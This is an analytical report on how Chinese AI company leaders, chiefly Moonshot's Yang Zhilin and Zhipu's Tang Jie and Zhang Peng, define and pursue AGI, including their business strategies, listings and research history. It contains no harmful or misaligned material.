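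Yang had a commercial argument against Zhu. He said that many companies had built decent businesses on customer-service software and dialogue systems, and then a general model could do the same work without their engineering. A start-up that rushes to fit a product to today's models risks the same outcome. Yang thought there were exceptions, such as writing advertising copy, where AI was already useful and had little room to improve. Everywhere else, he thought the company with the strongest model would also end up with the best application. If Yang was right about the technology, even someone who cared only about money would have reason to pursue AGI.

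Yang said the two problems in the middle layer would take two to three years to solve, possibly less. He also said that within three years (by early 2027) there would be "some degree of AGI", able to do many of the things people do today and perhaps do them better. He has not defined AGI more strictly than this. In November 2024 he said AGI was still at an early stage because models reasoned too weakly and had too few ways of interacting with people and the world.

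Yang says he was already looking for people to form a team when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. By his account, its release made available the investors and engineers he needed, and he realised that it was now possible to build an organisation for AGI from nothing. One night in the United States he worked out the computing costs and concluded that he needed at least $100 million within a few months. He told few people, since hardly anyone would have believed he could raise it.

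### The two names

Moonshot's Chinese name, Yue zhi anmian (月之暗面), means "the dark side of the moon" and comes from the Pink Floyd album. Yang explained the company's English and Chinese names on a 2024 podcast with Cao Xi, a partner at Monolith, one of Moonshot's investors. AI Proem's *Moonshot AI's Founder* (2025), a newsletter article that translates parts of the conversation, reports that the English name stands for something ambitious and difficult, like landing on the moon, and the Chinese name for the unknown. Yang said that people see only the lit side of the moon, and that AGI is like the dark side, mysterious but full of potential. He added that this matched the company's mission.

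On the same podcast he said he hires people who believe AGI is the only thing worth doing in the next decade. He had told Zhang that many engineers came to this conclusion in March and April 2023, after ChatGPT, so he was describing other engineers' view as well as his own.

### From users back to models

In 2024 Moonshot looked more like a consumer internet company than a research laboratory. Most Chinese rivals sold to businesses, whose spending was more predictable, but Yang said he had decided on consumers from the first day. Kimi Chat launched in October 2023 and could read 200,000 Chinese characters at once. Moonshot raised this limit to 2 million in early 2024, which brought Kimi into the mainstream, according to Caixin Global. In November 2024 the company claimed 36 million monthly users.

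Around February or March 2024, when he gave his two big interviews, Yang decided to put everything into Kimi and drop other products. Moonshot later stopped investing in overseas apps for character chat and video. He told reporters in November that a company running three businesses would be copying the technology giants without any of their advantages, and that too many staff would kill innovation. He still named user retention, the share of people who keep coming back, as the company's most important task. He believed that retention rose with the quality of the technology, so he could use it as a single measure of progress towards both gaining users and reaching AGI.

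DeepSeek made this harder to believe in early 2025, when a better model won it an enormous audience with almost no effort. Caixin Global reports that investors shifted their attention from user growth back to model capability, and that Moonshot cut its advertising, abandoned a model called K1 and concentrated on a more ambitious one, K2. AI Proem dates Moonshot's retreat from consumer products slightly earlier, to late 2024.

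When the two goals competed for money, Yang sacrificed product growth. That suggests AGI mattered more to him, although by then investors wanted the same thing and the decision lost him little of their goodwill. AI Proem reports Yang as saying that he and his team are "stubborn AGI purists", more interested in the future than in products or short-term profit. That was a fair description after K2, but it leaves out the year when Yang measured progress by how many users returned to an app.

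### The turn to open weights

Yang changed his position most clearly on whether to publish models. In February 2024 Zhang asked him why open models could not catch up with closed ones. He said that talent and money would gather around closed models, and that it would probably be unreasonable for a company with a leading model to give it away. Companies that had fallen behind might do so, he said, because their models were already worthless. On the podcast, according to AI Proem's summary, he warned that a few people could end up controlling AI, and argued that open and personalised models would help to prevent that by spreading the technology.

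Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K2 on 11 July 2025. The model had a trillion parameters, more than any earlier open-weight model, and developers downloaded it over 100,000 times within 48 hours. By the reasoning Yang gave Zhang, a company releases its weights when it is behind. That may be roughly why Moonshot did so, since DeepSeek had just overtaken Kimi with an open model, and a rival with private weights would have struggled to get developers' attention.

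He has since made a better argument for openness. In a March 2026 interview with China Daily, reposted by BCCCI as *Moonshot AI founder talks about future plans as Musk praises work*, he said that once open and closed models are about equally capable, open ones could win because many more people can build on them. Closed models would keep part of the market, but open ones might produce more output in total. This answers his earlier objection only if open models catch up, and in 2024 he had seen no sign that they would.

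Some companies have used the models in the way he described. Fortune (2026) reported that Anysphere, the San Francisco company that makes the coding tool Cursor, had acknowledged building one of its top products on Moonshot's K2.5. Moonshot published the weights again when it released the much larger K3 in July 2026, although it was preparing to list its shares and had more to lose by giving a model away.

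### A climb with no summit

In 2024 Yang told Zhang that running Moonshot was like driving towards a range of snow-capped mountains without knowing what was inside them. The AI Corner's *Yang Zhilin's Agent Playbook*, a digest of a 90-minute interview he gave in 2025 after K2 came out, reports that he returned to the image and argued that AGI has no finish line. According to the digest, he also distinguished reasoning from the ability to act as an agent. He said Anthropic's Claude was not the best reasoner but was one of the best agents, because developers build the two abilities in different ways.

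Yang has connected this open-ended picture with the phrase "the beginning of infinity", the title of a 2011 book by the Oxford physicist David Deutsch. Deutsch argues that people can always solve their problems by creating new knowledge, so progress need never stop. Yang was probably referring to the book, since an AGI without a finish line is much the same idea applied to one technology. But he could have got only his optimism from Deutsch, not his theory of AI. Yang thinks that next-token prediction and scaling lead to AGI, whereas *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, a recorded talk by Deutsch and Siskin, presents Deutsch's view that progress in AI is not progress in AGI, and that an AI program is the opposite of an AGI.

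Yang showed the same optimism in January 2026 at AGI-Next, a Beijing summit that Zhipu and Tsinghua University organised. According to the summary of his speech in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, he quoted a conversation in which he asked Kimi why people should keep developing AGI. Kimi answered that giving up AGI would mean giving up the upper bound of human civilisation, and that people must not let fear stop progress. This is odd evidence of Yang's own views, because the words came from his company's product, but he chose to repeat them.

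Most of the speech was again about long context. Yang argued that transformers beat older networks mainly on long texts, and that agents need this ability because they must keep track of everything they have done so far. K2 could use outside tools for 200 to 300 steps in a row. His engineers had also found a training procedure that got twice as much out of the same number of tokens. They had designed a form of attention, the mechanism a model uses to refer back to earlier text, that worked 6 to 10 times faster.

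In 2024 Yang didn't expect a chip shortage to hold Moonshot back over the next year or two, but efficiency later became a necessity. In a report on K3, Fortune (2026) quoted the company's president, Yutong Zhang, saying that Moonshot had known it didn't have "the luxury to simply scale up compute". Yang could fairly call the focus on efficiency consistent with his theory, because he had told Zhang Xiaojun that the greatest value of a new algorithm is to make scaling work better.

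He has been less consistent about what kind of economic good intelligence is. At AGI-Next he said that it isn't like electricity, because a token from one model is not equivalent to a token from another, and that future models would need more "taste". (On the podcast he had named Steve Jobs as his hero, a man who could scale taste.) Two months later he told China Daily that models were approaching parity and that the advantage would go to whoever built "token factories" fastest, with energy costs and computing infrastructure as the deciding factors. He also suggested that tokens could become equivalent to GDP as AI agents took over more productive work. This makes intelligence sound more like electricity, since factories and power stations both compete on volume and cost. The two positions can fit together if taste matters now and will matter less later, as his 50-year forecast implied. But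 each also serves a commercial interest, the first in selling access to models and the second in raising money for data centres.

Moonshot has also begun adding products again. In *Kimi's problem is not with its competitors, but with its starting point*, published in April 2026, the columnist Ermao listed a coding tool, a program that collects information from the web, a research assistant and a system for running many agents at once, all released within a few months. Ermao set these beside Yang's talk on stage about reasoning, agents and AI-led research. The products may again compete with the model for money and people, but the conflict is probably milder than it was in 2024. Advertising Kimi did little for the model, while a coding tool can at least help Moonshot's own engineers build the next one.

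Money is the harder constraint. Moonshot's funding rounds of known size, including a reported $2 billion in May 2026, total a little over $4 billion, far less than the tens of billions Yang said AGI would need. The planned Hong Kong listing would raise more, but it would also bring in shareholders who may be less patient than Yang. He owns about 51.8 percent of Moonshot's domestic entity, according to corporate filings cited by Caixin Global. If he keeps similar control of the listed company, he will be able to stick to a ten- or twenty-year plan even if other shareholders object.

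## What Zhipu's leaders have said

Zhipu went public in January 2026, so its leaders have had to explain AGI to shareholders as well as scientists. Tang Jie, the founder and chief scientist, talks about memory, self-awareness and the creation of knowledge, mostly to researchers and his own staff. Zhang Peng, the chief executive, talks mostly to investors and reporters, and sets a much lower bar for AGI than Tang does.

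### A slogan dated to 2019

Zhipu's slogan is that it will make machines think like humans. Tang used it as the title of his keynote at AGI-Next, the Beijing summit where Yang Zhilin also spoke, two days after Zhipu's shares began trading. In ChinaTalk's translation, he said that in 2019 he and his colleagues began asking whether machines could think "even just a little bit" like humans, and that they founded the company for that reason. Zhipu had used the same words when it applied to list in late 2025. In March 2026 it told shareholders, in Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*, that this had been its "sole objective" since 2019. (Knowledge Atlas Technology is Zhipu's registered name.)

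These statements all come from the months around the listing, so they are weak evidence of what anyone thought in 2019. Tang's lecture slides from 2024 are better evidence, because he showed them about a year before Zhipu first filed to list. One slide in Tang's *The ChatGLM's Road to AGI* lists four stages. The first is a chatbot that handles text, the second adds images and other media, the third is an assistant that operates a phone or computer through its screen, and the fourth is a robot that helps people in the physical world. After the fourth stage, Tang wrote "AGI?" As a system moves through the stages, it goes from waiting for requests to acting on its own initiative.

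Another slide has a diagram labelled "Our Plan since 2019". *Super intelligence*, a Chinese slide deck from Tang's laboratory, describes a similar diagram as a five-year plan begun that year. Both diagrams must have been drawn later, since they include GLM-130B and ChatGLM, which Tang's team released in 2022 and 2023. Tang may have had the outline first and added the model names afterwards, but the slides don't show which parts of the plan date from 2019.

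He and Zhang also give different accounts of when they turned to large models. Tang said that in 2019 his laboratory was doing well internationally in graph neural networks and knowledge graphs (two ways of handling data about how things are connected), and that it stopped both to work on large models. In a 2026 conversation with Fang Sanwen, founder of the investment site Xueqiu, which Geopolitechs' *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO* translates in full, Zhang said that AGI had been the goal from the first day. But he also said that the company began with academic applications and some services, and that OpenAI's GPT-3 convinced them in 2020 that large models might be a turning point. Both accounts may be right if the laboratory moved before the company did, though the publications on Tang's own timeline begin in 2020 and 2021, which fits Zhang's dates better.

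In his keynote, Tang summed up his 20 years at Tsinghua as two pieces of work, an academic search engine called AMiner and then large models, and said he had "happened to encounter" AGI. He thought it suited him because it would reward long, stubborn effort, which he compared to an addiction to coffee.

### What Tang thinks is missing

Tang's keynote was mainly a list of things that people can do and models can't. He compared the history of large models to the education of a child who first memorises many books, then learns to reason, and still has other abilities to acquire.

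One of these human abilities is combining sight, sound and touch into a single perception. Tang wants models to have it too and called this a priority for 2026, because AI systems need the ability to work for long periods on people's phones and computers. He said AI will have an occupation once it can complete long tasks. This is close to Liang Wenfeng's test, in which a model settles into an office and does an employee's job.

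Another missing ability is memory, along with continual learning. Tang said that people have short-term, working and long-term memory, and he added a fourth level, humanity's written record. He doubted that anything he knew counted as knowledge unless it reached that level. If nobody could record it on Wikipedia, he said, it would be noise to a future model.

The hardest item on his list was self-awareness, meaning a system that can explain why it produced something, what it is and what its goals are. He told the audience that specialists disagree about whether large models could ever have this, and that he was "somewhat supportive". He said AI might eventually be conscious.

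Tang was less committed than Yang to scaling. He said that making everything bigger still brings gains but is the dumbest way to get them, and that a company could spend one or two billion and get very little back. He wanted to measure "intelligence efficiency", the improvement a developer gets for each unit of investment. He was very confident that a new paradigm would emerge in 2026, perhaps in continual learning or memory, and said he hoped it would come from Zhipu. He gave no date for AGI.

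His idea of superintelligence is narrower than the usual one, which is a system that surpasses people in everything. He said that computers do three basic things: represent and compute on data, write programs, and search. They can already store more than people and search faster, and they may come to write more complicated logic than people can follow. Together, these abilities might amount to "so-called superintelligence", which would perhaps exceed people in certain areas.

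### Zhang's average human

Zhang told Fang that AGI has no authoritative definition and that whether anyone can achieve it depends on defining it sensibly. He preferred a definition based on behaviour, like Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. Under one such definition, AI becomes AGI when it reaches the average human level across a wide range of abilities. A company can then work backwards from each ability to the technology required. Zhang said Zhipu had its own definition but didn't spell it out. Companies inevitably have some freedom to choose their definition, but this also lets them declare success whenever they like.

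Like OpenAI, he described the path to AGI in five levels: learning and compressing knowledge, reasoning, self-learning, rudimentary consciousness and full consciousness. He thought current models were about halfway through the third. The last two fit badly with his definition of AGI, since a machine could match the average person at every task without anyone knowing whether it was conscious. Zhang seems to have taken the levels from the scientific side of the company, where Tang's interest in self-awareness would explain the last two.

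Elsewhere Zhang has said that Zhipu was founded to explore what AGI is, and has described a closed loop of brain, hands, world model and feedback. He has been cautious about timelines. In September 2025, a week after OpenAI's Sam Altman predicted superintelligence by the end of the decade, reporters asked Zhang for his view. According to Reuters, he said superintelligence was too vague a concept for a timeline, and that reaching or exceeding human intelligence by 2030 might mean surpassing people in one or several respects while still falling far short in many others. This forecast commits him to very little, because machines have surpassed people in at least one respect since IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997.

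Tang and Zhang agree that machines will overtake people unevenly. They differ more over why a company should pursue AGI, which Tang has never discussed as flexibly as Zhang. Zhang told Fang that American companies go straight for the frontier with concentrated capital, while Chinese companies have to turn each stage of progress into something useful, like a bird that keeps laying eggs along its route. He said Zhipu should keep to the AGI ideal, but that "when the market needs a certain form, we will become that form".

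### The letter of July 2026

Tang went further in a letter to employees in July 2026. He announced a "Touch High" plan, under which Zhipu would put AGI research ahead of short-term commercialisation, and wrote that "anything short of the summit is failure". TechNode summarised the letter from LatePost, a Chinese business outlet, and The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, quoted parts of it.

In the letter he defined AGI as the sum of human wisdom, and his test was whether a system could create knowledge comparable to the theory of relativity. This is much harder than Zhang's test. Hardly any human could pass it, so a machine that matched the average person at everything would fail. The test also fits Tang's remarks on memory in January, when he counted as knowledge only what a person adds to the common record.

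Tang named three goals for Zhipu. The first is long tasks, meaning that AI should manage large engineering projects as well as answer questions on the spot. The second is systems of agents, in which "digital employees" debate, share out resources and check one another's code. The third is self-evolution, in which AI systems train themselves and produce new knowledge by working with or against each other. Both newspapers list safety governance as a fourth priority.

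Only the third peak has much to do with relativity, and Tang had wanted it for some time. His 2024 slides included a planned system called GLM-zero that would instruct, reflect on and criticise itself. The first two describe products that Zhipu was already selling or about to sell. In March it had told shareholders that simple AI coding would develop into "digital engineers" that plan their own work, and then into systems that carry out long tasks. Enterprise agents brought in 165.7 million yuan in 2025, more than a fifth of Zhipu's revenue.

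The Standard called the plan a pivot, although Zhipu had told shareholders in March that it had only ever had one objective. Tang was either admitting that commercial work had taken up more of Zhipu's attention than the company had acknowledged, or giving an existing policy a new name. The accounts suggest the first explanation.

### Who pays for Zhipu

When Zhipu listed, most of its revenue came from installing models on customers' own machines. This business, reported as on-premises deployment, brought in 84.5 percent of revenue in 2024 and 73.7 percent in 2025. The customers were often state-owned enterprises and public bodies, which prefer to keep their data on site. One set of models helped a city monitor its buses and estimate when they would arrive.

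Zixuan Li, who runs Zhipu's chat and API services (an API lets other software use a model over the internet), told AI Proem's *Z.ai/ Zhipu* shortly before the listing that earlier models could only do "dirty work" such as customer service and data processing, which suited state-owned enterprises. He said that once the models could write code and use tools, Zhipu could sell them to software developers and technology companies instead. Another reason for the change was that state firms wouldn't use the API, while nine of the ten largest Chinese internet companies would.

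Since then, Zhipu has bet mainly on coding. In 2025 it launched the GLM Coding Plan, a subscription for developers. Li said the company chose subscriptions because customers who pay by the token switch models whenever they like, while people don't think to regret a subscription they hardly use. He said Zhipu charges 200 yuan for what Anthropic sells for $200, and admitted that the margin was thin. Zhipu says it had more than 242,000 paying developers by March 2026.

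Li gave AI Proem a commercial reason for the focus on coding, saying that people were using coding tools heavily. He mentioned "chasing AGI, or the IQ" as a second aim that the company had to balance against the first. Tang and Zhang connected the two aims more closely. Zhang called coding a general ability with enormous technical as well as commercial value. Tang argued in his keynote that programming is the only way a computer can act on the outside world, so it must be part of any general intelligence.

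Tang also gave an example of customer feedback improving the research. After Zhipu released GLM-4.5 in July 2025, users complained that it couldn't build a working version of the game Plants vs. Zombies from a single request. His team collected many real programming environments and trained the model in them with reinforcement learning. The next models did much better.

Zhipu's revenue still doesn't cover its research. Revenue rose 132 percent in 2025 to 724 million yuan (about $105 million), less than analysts had expected, according to South China Morning Post's *Zhipu AI revenue jumps 132% in first post-IPO report, missing estimates* (2026). Zhipu spent 3.18 billion yuan on research and development, more than four times its revenue, and lost 4.72 billion. Its adjusted loss, which excludes some items, was also 3.18 billion, so on that measure the business roughly broke even apart from research.

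### Whether the talk served the listing

Zhipu needed to raise money on the stock market because it was spending far more than it earned. It couldn't meet Hong Kong's ordinary financial tests for a listing, so it used the exchange's route for specialist technology companies. Caixin's *Zhipu AI Seeks Up to $640 Million in Hong Kong IPO* (2025) reported a price of HK$116.20 a share, which valued the company at HK$51.8 billion ($6.7 billion), or more than 60 times its 2025 revenue. A company that may build AGI is much easier to value that highly than one that installs software in government offices.

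Cyberport's *數碼港企業智譜港交所上市成「全球大模型第一股」市值破 528 億* (2026), a press release from the Hong Kong technology park where Zhipu has an office, called Zhipu the first listed company whose core business was the foundation models of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, and put "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese. Beijing Municipal Government's *'Global LLM First–Mover' Goes to Beijing* (2026) made the same claim in English but wrote "general-purpose artificial intelligence". The people promoting the listing understood that the phrase's ambiguity was useful, because investors could read it as a promise of AGI while officials took it to mean a useful industry.

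Zhipu's message to shareholders in March 2026 was even more commercial. In it, Zhipu said that the commercial value of AGI equals the upper bound of intelligence multiplied by the number of tokens customers use, and that intelligence determines the price a company can charge. The formula is therefore price times quantity, which is the revenue of any business and doesn't require AGI. The message also described Zhipu as a laboratory driven by "faith in AGI" whose advantage lay in having taken apart the essence of intelligence, although Zhang had told Fang that nobody had yet fully done that.

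All of this supports the charge that Zhipu used AGI to sell shares, but it doesn't show that its leaders made up the aim for that purpose. Tang's slides on the road to AGI predate the listing, though they were also promotional, offering ten million free tokens and ending with a recruitment notice. In *GLM*, another 2024 talk, Tang said that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had shown that his team's research was a generation behind. Two days after the listing, he told the AGI-Next audience that the gap between Chinese and American models might still be widening, which a founder concerned only with the share price would have been unlikely to say. He also said that Chinese developers were releasing open models partly to make themselves feel good.

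Zhang's remarks are harder to separate from the listing. He spoke on a podcast about choosing AGI over profit shortly before it, and he gave the Fang interview to an investment site. But he also made an argument that Tang's plan would later test. He said that one large Chinese platform had started on large models early, then pushed the team to make money from them, failed, and replaced the team. He thought Zhipu's advantage was that it could stay patient. That advantage may be smaller now that Zhipu is listed and has to report its revenue twice a year.

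Tang's July promise carries some weight because he didn't need it to sell the original shares. By late July they were trading at HK$1,317, more than eleven times the issue price, according to The Bamboo Works' *Knowledge Atlas Tech Joint (2513.HK)*. But they had fallen by more than half from their peak of HK$2,980, and investors who had bought them because of the AGI plan might have wanted to hear that it hadn't changed. Tang could also expect a letter to the whole staff of a listed company to reach the press. It is hard to tell from the letter alone whether he was restraining the company's commercial side or reassuring its shareholders, and he may have been doing both.

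He was also giving up little when he made the promise. Caixin's *Zhipu Revenue Rises Nearly 400% as Cloud Business Gains Ground* (2026) reported on 1 September that revenue in the first half of the year was 954 million yuan, more than in the whole of 2025, driven by a shift towards cloud services. This is well below what To Vima's figure of $1 billion in annual recurring revenue by July might suggest. At $1 billion a year, Zhipu would have been earning more than 570 million yuan a month, against an average of about 160 million from January to June. Both figures can be right only if sales rose very steeply at the end of the period, or if To Vima's figure includes contracts that customers have yet to pay for.

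Zhipu has not had to give up revenue for AGI as DeepSeek did in 2025. Liang cut prices, but Zhipu raised the price of its coding subscription by 30 percent in February 2026. By March it was charging 83 percent more for API calls than at the end of 2025, and demand still exceeded the supply of chips. Some of this was sensible, because the company can't fund research by selling at a loss. But the shortage also makes the conflict between research and sales more concrete, since Zhipu can't use the same chip to serve customers and train its next model at once. At AGI-Next, Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers already took up the vast majority of his team's computing power. Zhipu's half-year figures stop at the end of June, before Tang wrote his letter, so the accounts for the second half of 2026 will be the first that could show the company giving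 up sales for research.

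## The case that the missions grew from Chinese research

One explanation is that Zhipu's Tang got the aim of AGI from his own field in China, years before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. On this view, Tsinghua had already trained the researchers, a state-backed laboratory in Beijing had already named AGI as its goal and built very large models, and Liang had already bought the chips. ChatGPT then brought money and attention to work that was under way. The argument is strongest for Tang, who has the longest record of published research.

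### From an academic search engine to WuDao

Tang's group at Tsinghua has run AMiner, its academic search engine, since 2006. According to Tang's homepage, it covers more than 136 million researchers and 200 million papers. Much of the difficulty lay in language. To list a researcher's papers correctly, a program has to work out whether two articles by "J. Wang" have the same author, and Tang's group published several papers on that problem alone. By 2022 the group had also trained a language model on academic data to support such services. So Tang could plausibly have moved from AMiner to large language models without the example of ChatGPT.

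He did have to change direction, though, possibly later than 2019, the year he now gives. In January 2020 he published an essay, *浅谈人工智能的下一个十年* ("On the next decade of artificial intelligence"), which opens with the AI strategies of China, the United States and other countries and then looks for inspiration in the history of AI since Alan Turing. His homepage lists a link with nearly the same title under his research on graph networks, which he says his laboratory dropped in favour of large models.

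Tang also gave a podcast interview in English before ChatGPT existed, when he had no reason to claim priority over it. In the transcript, Eye on AI's *Wudao 2.0* (2022), he said he had the idea in 2018 of training a model on all the data in the world, and that his team officially started work around the beginning of October 2020. The transcript is dated January 2022, but Tang was probably speaking in 2021, because he described 2018 as three years ago. However, the idea he dated to 2018 was about the amount of data, not about machines that think.

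The project was WuDao (悟道, roughly "awakening to the way"), which Tang led at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) with more than 100 scientists. BAAI unveiled the first version in March 2021. Synced (2021), an AI news site, introduced it by listing things GPT-3 still couldn't do, such as complex reasoning, and said BAAI wanted to promote China's own large models and explore "universal intelligence". Version 2.0 followed on 1 June with 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3. Tsinghua University's *A big new player in large-scale natural-language AI* called it the largest language model in the world.

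WuDao 2.0's parameter count is a poor guide to how good the model was. It used mixture of experts, a design that divides a model into many specialised parts and sends each piece of input to only a few of them, so most of the parameters are idle at any moment. GPT-3 uses all of its parameters every time. Tang told Eye on AI that his team's image generator had done better than OpenAI's DALL-E when the team compared them, but that the team had never compared WuDao's language ability with GPT-3's because it couldn't get access to GPT-3. He also said that in June his team had partly trained a model with 100 trillion parameters, only to prove that it could.

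The team's new method for training language models, called GLM (General Language Model), lasted longer, and Zhipu still uses the name. BERT, a model Google released in 2018, learns by filling in hidden words, which makes it good at understanding text. The GPT models learn by continuing a text, which makes them good at writing. A GLM model learns to fill in whole hidden stretches of text, one token at a time, so it can do both. The "general" in the name refers to this range of tasks, so it is closer to the weaker sense of *tongyong* than to AGI.

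The claim that Tang's team was a year and a half ahead of ChatGPT must be based on WuDao 2.0, which came out 18 months before it. GLM-130B, the model from which Zhipu's chatbot descends, came out in August 2022 according to Tang's own timeline, less than four months before ChatGPT. Neither model is a fair comparison, because OpenAI made ChatGPT by taking a model that had already learned from huge amounts of text and teaching it to hold a conversation, using written examples and people's ratings of its answers. Tang's team did the same to GLM-130B to make ChatGLM, which it released in March 2023, after ChatGPT. The earlier OpenAI model most like WuDao is GPT-3, which came out in mid-2020, about a year before WuDao 2.0, so Tang's team was early for China but behind OpenAI.

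### AGI as an aim in 2021

The clearest uses of AGI as a purpose in China before ChatGPT come from BAAI, which the science ministry and the Beijing city government helped set up in 2018 and gave much of its money. *Chinese AI lab challenges Google, OpenAI with a model of 1.75 trillion parameters* (Du, 2021), an article on the launch of WuDao 2.0 for the technology site PingWest, described BAAI's ultimate purpose as solving the fundamental problems that stand in the way of AGI. BAAI's chairman, Zhang Hongjiang, told the launch conference that "the way to artificial general intelligence is big models and big computer". Global Times reported him more cautiously, as saying that large models and immense computing power together offered a plausible road map to AGI.

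Zhang Hongjiang treated AGI as something to work toward, which suggests he used the term in its strong sense. The rest of Du's article is less clear, because Du explains AGI as AI that can do more than one kind of task, and WuDao could already handle both text and images. Huang Tiejun, BAAI's director, seems to have meant something larger. He said big models alone wouldn't achieve AGI, and that BAAI was also building a model for physics and another for the life sciences, which it would eventually fuse with WuDao.

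Tang's podcast interview is better evidence, because he spoke in English and said what he expected machines to do. He named general artificial intelligence among his research interests and said the final goal for WuDao was to do something "beyond the Turing test". He was sure that AI would outperform people at most cognitive tasks within 10 to 20 years, and he thought machines would be conscious after 50 years. Connor Leahy, an open-source AI researcher who joined the interview, asked about warnings that such machines could be dangerous. Tang replied that governments should act on general AI but not on pre-trained models like his own. So he didn't regard WuDao as general AI, and he meant more by the term than a model that can do many things.

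The interview shows that Tang had AGI as a long-term aim at least a year before ChatGPT. But he was speaking as a professor and the leader of WuDao, and he never mentioned Zhipu, which was then about two years old. He also didn't present AGI as his next priority, and described the applications his team was planning with more than 30 large Chinese companies as more urgent than making the model bigger. The interview therefore supports Zhipu's account of its founder better than its claim to have had a "sole objective" since 2019.

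The statement on Tang's homepage about teaching machines to think like humans is weaker evidence than it seems. To Vima dates it to "several years ago", but the current passage also mentions ChatGLM and its nearly 10 million downloads, so Tang must have written or revised it after ChatGPT came out. He also compares his team's models to OpenAI's GPT series there.

Other uses of the Chinese phrase from this period are hard to interpret. In May 2021 an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Huawei and a development zone in Wuhan announced a platform for "autonomously controllable" *tongyong rengong zhineng*. Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025) translate this as AGI in *Wuhan's AI Development*. They also report that the immediate aim was to bring AI into the city's industry, science and commerce, which fits the translation "general-purpose AI" at least as well.

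### Yang between Pittsburgh and Beijing

Yang's career before and after his doctorate supports the Chinese account. To Vima reports that Tang nominated him for Tsinghua's top academic award, and that after his doctorate he returned to China and helped with Tang's research. Tang's homepage lists him as a co-author of the GLM paper and of P-Tuning, a method for adapting a large model to a new task by training a small set of extra inputs while the model stays fixed. Tang told Eye on AI that P-Tuning was one of the new directions his team was pursuing with WuDao. Yang's first company, Recurrent AI, also worked with Huawei on its Pangu language model in 2021. So by the time ChatGPT appeared, Yang had helped build some of China's first large models.

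But in between, he did the work that made his name, Transformer-XL and XLNet, with colleagues at Google and at Carnegie Mellon in Pittsburgh. Earlier transformers read long texts in separate blocks and forgot each block before starting the next. Transformer-XL keeps its results from the previous block, so it can refer back to them. Yang's later belief that every problem is really a long-context problem is easy to trace to this paper. XLNet learns to predict the words of a text in many orders. This lets it use the context on both sides of a word, as BERT does, while still predicting one word at a time, as GPT does.

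GLM also combines the strengths of BERT and GPT, but by a different method. Yang had worked on the same problem in Pittsburgh two years earlier, so he may have brought part of the idea to Beijing. The exchange continued after he left, and Tang has published a paper with Ruslan Salakhutdinov, who had supervised Yang at Carnegie Mellon. By 2021 Yang, Tang and Salakhutdinov were working on similar problems, and it makes little sense to call their research either Chinese or American.

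All of this concerns methods. Yang's best-known statements about pursuing AGI date from 2024, and he says ChatGPT made a company devoted to AGI possible. He may well have wanted such a company earlier, but his first company sold language software to businesses, and a researcher can spend years improving language models without thinking that they lead to AGI.

### Liang's chips

Liang had no laboratory or mentor of this kind, and the evidence in his case is mostly financial. Yu wrote in 2023 that Liang was already convinced in 2008 that AI would change the world, when he was studying it at Zhejiang University and few people agreed. After graduating he rented a cheap flat in Chengdu and tried applying AI in one field after another until it worked in finance. Yu gave no source for this, but she presumably heard it from Liang, 15 years after the event. The belief was also less ambitious than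 an AGI mission, since someone could be sure in 2008 that AI would change the world and be thinking only of better search engines and factories.

Liang told Yu that High-Flyer went from a single graphics card to 100 in 2015 and 1,000 in 2019. In 2019 it founded a separate AI company, which built a supercomputer called Firefly I with about 1,100 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that train neural networks) for about 200 million yuan. Two years later it put 1 billion yuan into Firefly II, which had about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. The business outlet Caijing Eleven counted no more than five companies in China with over 10,000 GPUs in 2023, and those it named besides High-Flyer were big technology firms. Yu therefore concluded that High-Flyer had the computing power to train something like ChatGPT before those firms did.

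Liang denied that his fund bought the cards to improve its price predictions, an obvious motive for a firm managing 100 billion yuan. He said a few cards would have been enough for investing alone. He also said his team did a good deal of research outside investment, but his example was whether a single paradigm could describe the entire financial market, and whether such paradigms applied more broadly. This question is more general than predicting share prices, though a fund manager would have reason to ask it. The motive he gave, curiosity about what AI could do, is enough to explain the purchases without a plan to build AGI.

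Liang also told Yu about his influences and named no Chinese work. He said the great shock for people in the field was AlexNet, a University of Toronto neural network that revived a dormant line of research in 2012 by sharply cutting the error rate in image recognition. In 2020, GPT-3 made it clear that progress would need a lot of computing power. High-Flyer invested in Firefly II the following year, though he said most people still couldn't see why. He began to hire DeepSeek's team at the end of 2022, as ChatGPT was becoming popular.

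Liang hardly spoke in public before 2023, so the lack of an earlier statement about AGI is not evidence either way. His chip purchases show he was willing to spend heavily on AI long before it was fashionable. He also meets the standard he gave Yu for recognising believers in AI, that they buy cards in bulk and were there before the boom. But his largest purchase came after the release of GPT-3, and DeepSeek's team was formed after ChatGPT came out.

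### The embodied path

Some Chinese scientists have an older and more distinctive idea of AGI, in which a machine can't be generally intelligent without a body, or at least an environment to act in. Qian writes that Zhang Bo, who directs Tsinghua's Institute for Artificial Intelligence, pioneered research on this approach in China in the 1980s. Zhang thinks most work on AI has wrongly separated thinking from the body and its surroundings. In his view, the path to AGI begins with language models that interact with people, continues with agents that act in virtual worlds, and ends with robots that act in the physical world.

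His writing from before ChatGPT shows the same dissatisfaction with any single method. *迈向第三代人工智能* ("Towards third-generation artificial intelligence"), which Zhang, Zhu and Su published in September 2020, reviewed two rival traditions in AI, programming machines with symbols and rules and training neural networks. It argued that each imitates the human mind from one side only and cannot reach real human intelligence alone, and it called for a third generation of AI that would combine them. When the journal accepted the article in August 2020, a few months after GPT-3 came out, a leading Tsinghua scientist and his colleagues were aiming at human intelligence but rejected the idea that bigger neural networks would be enough.

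Zhu Songchun went further and in 2020 founded the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI). Its mission is to find a unified theory of AI in order to create general intelligent agents. In 2005 he had created what BIGAI calls the first large set of annotated images, but he came to think that large data sets weren't enough for true intelligence. He draws instead on the Chinese philosophy of Wang Yangming, which holds that the reality we see comes from how our minds perceive it. CNA's *The China AI and Autonomy Report Issue 7* (2022) noted an essay of his on WeChat arguing that AGI research should focus more on giving AI human subjectivity and emotions. His goal is AGI in the strong sense, and it owes little to OpenAI.

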